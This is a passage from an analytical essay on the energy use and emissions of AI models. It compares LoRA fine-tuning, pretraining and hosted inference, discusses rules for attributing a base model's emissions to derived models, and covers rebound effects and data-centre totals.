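B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so together they contain few parameters. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the two contain 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% as many. Developers often add adapters to only some of the matrices. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which adapted a model with 8 billion parameters to the energy industry, trained 10.5 million adapter parameters, or 0.13% as many as the model has.

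LoRA saves at most about a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, even when it trains only 0.13% of the parameters. Full fine-tuning takes six operations per parameter for every token, and LoRA skips only the two that work out how each original parameter should change. At the 10¹¹ operations per joule assumed earlier, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 1.3 kWh in full and 0.9 kWh with LoRA. In *EURO-5K*, LoRA and full fine-tuning of BERT used about the same energy.

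LoRA saves much more memory, because the computer needs to store corrections only for the adapters. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the original parameters to four bits each, which shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 GB to 4 GB. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) notes that this lets people fine-tune models with billions of parameters on consumer GPUs. LoRA therefore does more to support the claim that small-data training doesn't need a data centre than the claim that it saves energy.

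LoRA's effect on quality varies. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3 to 13% of the parameters. In *EURO-5K*, LoRA saved no energy, and BERT's F1 score was 0.77 with LoRA compared with 0.87 with full fine-tuning.

Either kind of fine-tuning uses very little energy compared with training from scratch. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives figures for both stages of training Olmo 3, based on measured GPU power and an allowance for the rest of the data centre. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from general text.

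| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 303,950 kWh | 1,422,705 kWh |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 196 kWh | 875 kWh |

Pretraining the smaller model used about 1,550 times as much energy as this fine-tuning. The fine-tuning itself used 1.7 billion tokens, far more than most small projects have. The 0.2 kWh run in *EURO-5K* used less than a millionth of the energy used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

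A small project would rarely pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model, though. The realistic alternative to fine-tuning is to train a small model from scratch, such as the earlier example with 125 million parameters and ten passes through 100 million tokens. That run used 2.1 kWh and emitted 0.9 kg. Fine-tuning can emit the same amount or less, but only if the emissions from training the base model (the model it starts from) are excluded.

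### None, all or a share of the base model's emissions

Suppose someone fine-tunes Olmo 3 7B for four hours on one data-centre GPU. In *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) calculate that a run of this length on a similar model uses 1.76 kWh and emits 0.70 kg of CO2e. Generating the electricity for the final training of the Olmo 3 7B base model emitted about 104,700 kg. The fine-tuned model's total depends on how much of the base model's emissions the accounting rule includes.

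| Rule | Base model's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 kg |
| All | 104,700 kg | 104,701 kg |
| Equal share among 1,000 fine-tuned models | 105 kg | 105 kg |
| Share by use: 10,000 of 10 billion requests | 0.1 kg | 0.8 kg |

The numbers of models and requests are illustrative. Including the base model's own trial runs, at Olmo 3's ratio, would make the base model's contribution five or six times as large.

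The argument for counting none of a base model's training emissions is that they have already happened, and one more download doesn't add to them. This approach works for judging whether one person's choice raises or lowers emissions. But developers train new base models partly because people use the old ones, so a million downloads together may add to emissions even if a single download doesn't. Also, if the developer doesn't publish the base model's emissions and users count none of them, they don't appear in anyone's accounts.

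Counting emissions from all the trial runs and earlier models shows what it took to produce the finished model. Marks and colleagues counted this way and attributed roughly 15,000 kg of emissions to their tiny image generator. But adding up such figures across models can count the same emissions more than once. If 1,000 fine-tuned models each report their shared base model's full 104,700 kg, the total is 1,000 times what the base model emitted.

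Sharing the impact of training a model among its users avoids double counting, but nobody knows in advance how many users there will be. The first person to fine-tune the model would be assigned all of the impact, and each later one would reduce everyone's share. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) counts only the impacts for which the model's developers were responsible, because unknown third parties can reuse and modify an open model.

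### Whether fine-tuned models outweigh their base

Raza and colleagues argue that counting only base models misses a growing part of the footprint. A fine-tuning run emits little, but one base model can have hundreds or thousands of derivatives, and people may make more of them as runs get cheaper. They checked ten model pages on Hugging Face. Four of the five base models disclosed emissions, but none of the five derivatives did, although all five named their base model. They propose a short, voluntary report for each model, listing its hardware, running time, energy, emissions, water use and base model. Public dashboards could then add up the reported figures.

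Their proposal is sensible, but their main example doesn't support the claim that derivatives can outweigh the base. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Meta's Llama 3, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and conclude that the total is 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours used to train the base models. Even if all 146 took 500 hours, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the base. Matching the base would take 15,400 derivatives of that size. Including trial runs could raise the share to about 13%, if the ratio were the same as for fine-tuning Olmo 3, where all runs together took 14 times as many GPU-hours as the final ones.

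Wang and colleagues estimated that fine-tuned models accounted for 7% of the emissions from popular models on Hugging Face, which also suggests that derivatives emit less. The study left out models with few downloads, which probably include most derivatives. Better reporting could show how much those derivatives add.

The opposing view is that reuse spreads a cost already paid. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, express this in a formula for the footprint of each use of a model. Leaving out hardware, it is:

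footprint per use = emissions from running it once + (trial runs + training) ÷ total number of uses

As a base model is used more, the share of its training footprint that falls on each use approaches zero. For OLMo 2 7B, Fernandez and colleagues find that the footprint per use depends heavily on the number of uses until that number reaches tens of billions. Training can therefore add almost nothing to each use of a popular base model, but it adds a lot to each use of one that few people download.

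Fine-tuning an existing model emits far less than training a similar one, but the emissions from a very large number of fine-tuning runs could still add up. Reusing a model reduces emissions only when it replaces training that would have emitted more. If 1,000 people fine-tune a shared model and each would otherwise have trained a large one, the saving is very large. In practice, few of them would have done so, and the actual saving is smaller.

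### When a "small-data" model rests on a large one

An artist who fine-tunes a model on 300 drawings uses a small dataset, but the result also depends on the base model's data. The base model Olmo 3 7B, for instance, was trained on 6 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. Calling the fine-tuned model "small-data" without naming its base suggests that 300 drawings were enough to produce it, so "fine-tuned on 300 drawings" is more accurate.

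The artist can still truthfully say that the fine-tuning emitted little. The statement should cover all the runs, including failed ones, and name the base model and any published emissions figure for it. Listing the two figures separately lets readers apply whichever accounting rule they prefer. The fine-tuning figure isn't evidence that good models need little data or energy, because the base model needed a lot of both.

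Someone who trains from scratch on a small dataset can make that stronger claim, as long as no large model was used to select the data or generate extra examples. The model will usually be much less capable than a large one, so the claim holds only for tasks the smaller model can do well enough.

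## Using the model after training, and how savings get spent

A model uses energy every time someone runs it, so a full account has to include its working life:

lifetime energy = training energy + number of uses × energy per use

Suppose an artist trains a model with the ten-hour, 0.5 kWh laptop run and shows it in a gallery, where the same laptop runs it at 50 watts for eight hours a day. After 30 days, the exhibition has used 12 kWh, and training accounts for 4% of the total energy. Training on half as much data would have saved 2% of the total. If the artist needed 25 training runs to get a good result, training and exhibition would each account for about half of the energy used.

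In *Efficiency is Not Enough*, Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023) sort ways of saving energy by the stage of a model's life they affect. They list methods that need less data as saving energy only during development, and note that using a model can account for up to 90% of its lifetime computation.

Using a popular commercial model can consume more energy than training it within months. Training GPT-4 took 32.8 GWh, by the earlier estimate. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses an average of 0.34 Wh per answer, so the same energy would produce about 96 billion answers. ChatGPT users were sending a billion messages a day by December 2024, and at that rate they would reach 96 billion in just over three months. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models and years.

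The best-known energy split for a large operator comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that inference took about 60% of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019 to 2021 and training about 40%. Large operators seldom publish this split, and Google's most detailed recent study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), does not cover training. The share for inference may have grown since 2021 as chatbots spread, but training runs have grown too.

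### Replacing a large hosted model

Small-scale training has its best chance of saving energy when the finished model replaces many calls to a large model on a company's servers. The number of uses needed to recover the training energy is:

uses to break even = training energy ÷ (energy per hosted use − energy per use of the small model)

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy used by the company's hosted Gemini assistant. They recorded the power of the machines serving Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the rest of the server, and 0.02 Wh each for idle spare machines and data-centre overheads. At that rate, the small model would have to replace about 2,100 Gemini prompts to recover the 0.5 kWh used to train it, even if running it used no energy.

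Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a minority of prompts use far more energy than the rest, so the average is probably higher. They report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so in May 2024 the same training run would have equalled only about 63 prompts. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so switching to a smaller default model would also lower it.

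In the earlier comparison using Mistral's emissions figure, the laptop run was equivalent to only about 195 pages. Mistral has not published the energy use behind that figure, so the tenfold difference is hard to explain.

Newer figures cover more kinds of use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them to count the same parts of the data centre. The table compares several of the adjusted estimates with the 0.5 kWh run.

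| Use of a hosted model | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Uses equal to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1,500 |
| One image | 1.22 | 0.63–13 | 410 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 106 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 4 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 3 |

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model repeatedly to carry out a software task. Each request includes a record of the work so far, so requests get longer as the task proceeds. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites logs from GitHub Copilot's agent, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in ordinary chat. The server had already processed and stored about 93% of those tokens, which saves much of the work. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured energy use and found that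 several agents working together generally use even more.

The agent figure is also the least certain. It comes from one analyst's usage logs and assumed values for the energy per token, because no provider has published measurements. The comparison with three agent tasks only indicates scale, since a model trained on a few hundred examples can't write software. Such a model could replace hosted calls for a narrow, repetitive job, like sorting documents or producing images in one style.

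### Small classifiers against large language models

Two researchers at the German Environment Agency tested such a job in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. They used 378 public comments on Germany's search for a nuclear waste site, which officials had sorted into 14 topics. They trained small models on half the comments and used them to classify the other half. They gave the large language models only instructions and a list of topics. The researchers repeated the test on ten different splits of the comments, and then on samples of 200 texts from each of four public datasets.

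The table shows the most accurate model of each kind, or the more efficient one where two tied. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and energy is the amount used to classify 189 comments or 200 texts on a server with H100 GPUs.

| Texts | Small model: accuracy | Energy (Wh) | Large model: accuracy | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste comments | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 48.7 |
| News topics | 0.83 | under 0.01 | 0.88 | 34.2 |
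| Reviews, one to five stars | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 8.4 |
| Emotions | 0.59 | under 0.01 | 0.61 | 670 |

On the nuclear waste comments, the small model was more accurate than the large one and used about 1/400 as much energy. The large model used 0.26 Wh per comment, close to the figure for Google's median prompt. The researchers did not count training energy, but training the small model mainly involved converting another 189 comments into numbers. That should take about as much energy as converting the test comments, or 0.12 Wh. Using the small model instead of the large one for a single comment would therefore save more energy than the training used.

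The other datasets show how much this depends on the task. Large models did much better on both sets of reviews, where a small model would have used almost no energy but often been wrong. On the emotions dataset, the most accurate large model, which used extended reasoning, scored only 0.02 higher than the small one. Another large model used 8.8 Wh and scored within 0.01 of the best.

The comparison could be biased for or against the large models. A few examples in the prompt might have made them more accurate, but they may also have seen the public datasets during their own training, which would have inflated their accuracy. The small model finished the nuclear waste comments in under two seconds, less than the time between two of CodeCarbon's readings, so its energy figure is approximate, but even a tenfold error would leave a wide gap in energy use. The small model also relied on an existing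 language model with 278 million parameters to turn each comment into numbers, so it didn't learn from 189 examples alone.

### Why an answer at home can use more energy

Running a general-purpose model at home may use more energy per answer than running it in a data centre. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A busy server batches requests from many users, so it can read the parameters once and produce the next token for all their answers, whereas a home computer with one user reads them all for a single token.

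Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, works out the cost for Apple's Mac Studio. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for the newest version, and a speed of 19.69 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model:

300 watts ÷ 19.69 tokens per second ≈ 15 joules per token

An answer of 500 tokens then takes about 2 Wh, six times OpenAI's average for ChatGPT. Adolf treats this as an upper limit, because average power is below the peak and Apple ran the model uncompressed. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 should cut the energy by a factor of three or four, to between 0.5 and 0.7 Wh. That is one and a half to two times the ChatGPT figure, but OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated that figure, and it may be for a model of a very different size.

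Laboratory measurements support this explanation. In nearly every test in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026), processing eight requests at once instead of one cut energy per token by more than 80%. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that a newer data-centre GPU used 12 to 20 times less energy per request when it served 64 requests together than when it served one. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports a smaller, three- to fivefold gain from larger batches, and notes that each user waits longer for an answer.

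*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) provides the most useful check on Adolf's figure. It tested a server with eight H100s. Handling one request at a time, the server used from 9.8 joules per token, for a model that uses 12 billion of its parameters at once, to 33 joules, for a model that uses all 70 billion. The Mac Studio's 15 joules for 27 billion parameters is within that range, so a nearly idle data-centre server is no more efficient than a good desktop. With a normal load of requests, the server used on average 6.6 times less energy per token.

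Direct comparisons of energy use at home and in data centres are less reliable. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per question for large open models on a Mac Studio and 1.6 Wh for commercial models in the cloud, but the cloud figure is an assumption taken from other research, and the models were different. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026), a low-power Jetson board used less energy than a GPU server for the same test, and a server's CPU used by far the most. A server has little advantage when it isn't serving many users at once.

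Home use can also save energy if the model is small, because there are fewer parameters to read. If energy per token falls in proportion to size, a model with 1.7 billion parameters would need about 0.9 joules per token on the Mac Studio, or 0.13 Wh for 500 tokens. That is 0.11 Wh less than Google's median prompt, so about 4,500 answers would offset a 0.5 kWh training run. The full 27-billion-parameter model would never offset its training energy, because each answer uses 2 Wh, more than the one it replaces.

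Comparing energy per answer overstates the savings from a small model that often fails. *AgentStop* (2026) ran question-answering agents on consumer devices and found that each failed question wasted about 0.10 Wh with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.35 Wh with a 30-billion-parameter one. But the larger model answered nearly three times as many questions correctly. A user who turns to a hosted model after each failure uses energy on both attempts.

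### The rebound effect

Even a real saving per run or per answer can disappear if people respond by doing more. Wright and colleagues describe a developer who improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU time, and the developer uses the opportunity to train on more data and try more settings. Economists measure how much of the saving such extra use cancels:

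rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

Suppose the developer used to make 20 runs at 2 kWh each, or 40 kWh in total. At 0.5 kWh per run, the same 20 runs would use 10 kWh and save 30 kWh. If the developer makes 50 runs instead, they use 25 kWh and save 15 kWh, so the rebound is 50%. With 100 runs, the total rises to 50 kWh, more than before the improvement. This is Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

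Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, call this kind of response direct rebound, because people use more of what became cheaper. Indirect rebound occurs when they spend the saving on something else, as when an artist who no longer pays for cloud computing buys a new laptop. Economy-wide rebound covers larger changes, such as new industries that cheap computing makes possible.

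*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that direct rebound requires demand to respond to cost. Economists call the strength of this response elasticity. In a simple model where the energy and cost of each run both fall to a quarter, the number of runs doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, so total energy use halves. At an elasticity of 1, runs quadruple and total energy use stays the same. At 1.5, runs increase eightfold and total energy use doubles.

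For someone training a model at home, time matters more than the price of electricity. Half a kWh costs about 8 US cents, which is unlikely to stop anyone, but a ten-hour wait might. A change that makes training faster is therefore more likely to cause a rebound than one that only reduces the computer's power draw. When faster training prompts the repeated attempts that Vigliensoni and colleagues welcome, those attempts are a direct rebound. They may well be worth the energy, but an estimate of the savings has to include the energy they use.

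### Rebound or ordinary growth

As with training energy, growth in use doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although its chips had become more efficient. Morand and colleagues cite a finding that AI's share of Google's energy use stayed constant while the total rose. Neither trend shows what would have happened without the efficiency gains.

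Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that dot-com-era forecasts of soaring energy use turned out wrong, partly because data centres became much more efficient. But they don't think AI will necessarily follow the same path.

Elsworth and colleagues report a 33-fold saving in energy per prompt at Google over one year, but not the number of prompts. Total energy for prompts fell if the number of prompts grew less than 33-fold and average energy per prompt fell as much as the median. Even with the number of prompts, we could not measure the rebound, because people may have sent more prompts for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as finding Gemini already installed on a new phone.

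Separating direct rebound from growth that would have happened anyway requires a comparison group. A university could give faster computers to a randomly chosen half of a class and measure everyone's electricity use for a term. Any increase in training runs that both groups share would have happened anyway, while additional runs in the group with faster computers are direct rebound. Companies could learn something similar by cutting the price of one model while keeping the price of a comparable one unchanged, or by introducing a faster version in some regions first.

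Without such evidence, neither side can assume its conclusion. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that AI's total footprint may not fall even if developers train fewer large models and fine-tune existing ones instead. Companies can add cheaper models to search engines, office software and phones, and each addition looks small by itself.

### Small-scale training in the world total

The IEA estimates that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its main projection for 2030 is 945 TWh. Bahi cites these figures along with a newer forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, 31% of it in servers designed for AI. That makes about 175 TWh for AI servers, or an average of 20 gigawatts.

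If a million people each avoided one 0.5 kWh training run, they would save 0.5 GWh, which AI servers use in 90 seconds. Avoiding 25 runs each would save enough to run the servers for about 38 minutes. Changing how people use AI could save more. If a million people each gave a coding agent one fewer task per day, they would save about 55 GWh a year at Bahi's estimate. That is 110 times the saving from avoiding one training run each, but only 0.03% of what AI servers use in a year.

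Bahi also calculates that if a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and gave agents ten tasks every day, this would add about 63 gigawatts of power demand, nearly as much as all the world's data centres draw in 2026. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The short answers account for less than half a percent of the total, so it depends almost entirely on the uncertain figure for agent tasks.

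### From one person to a whole field

One person's choice to train on a small scale makes no visible difference to these totals. Supporters can reply that habits spread, and that the effect of the whole field changing should be judged separately. The three main arguments for this vary in strength.

The best-supported effect is on norms, the methods that people in a field try first. Institute for Research Software's *Hidden Figures, Hidden Costs*, a guide for researchers published in November 2026, recommends using small models for small tasks and asking whether a task needs AI at all. The German Environment Agency researchers similarly advise public bodies to test a simple classifier first and adopt a large language model only if it is clearly better. At the rates they measured for the nuclear waste comments, an agency that classified a million texts would use 0.6 kWh with the simple classifier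 instead of 257 kWh with the large language model. That would save more than 99% of the electricity, but the amount is so small that agencies would have to classify nearly seven trillion texts this way to save 1% of what AI servers use. The same norm would save more per task if it discouraged people from using reasoning models and agents where they don't need them.

A second argument is that methods that run on ordinary hardware let people without a data centre build and study models. This access is valuable whatever it does to emissions, and it could raise or lower energy use. The Institute for Research Software welcomes wider access but warns that more people can now run code, and that each run "feels cheap to the person pressing the button". Newcomers add to energy use, but they might also discover more efficient methods. If a large developer adopted one that cut 1% from the energy of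 a training run the size of GPT-4's, it would save 328,000 kWh, as much as 656,000 of the laptop runs use.

The third argument is that small models will reduce demand for large ones. This could save the most energy, but it has the least evidence behind it. Small models can replace large ones only for some tasks, and other customers may use any GPU capacity this frees. Supporters would need to show that organisations that adopt small models use large hosted models less, and that providers then buy less hardware or train less.

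Wright and colleagues think efficiency has to be combined with other measures, including regulation. A fixed limit is the simplest way to prevent a direct rebound. If a university department gives its members a yearly energy budget for computing, more efficient training lets them run more experiments without increasing total energy use. BabyLM similarly limits the number of words a model may process, although it does not cap energy.
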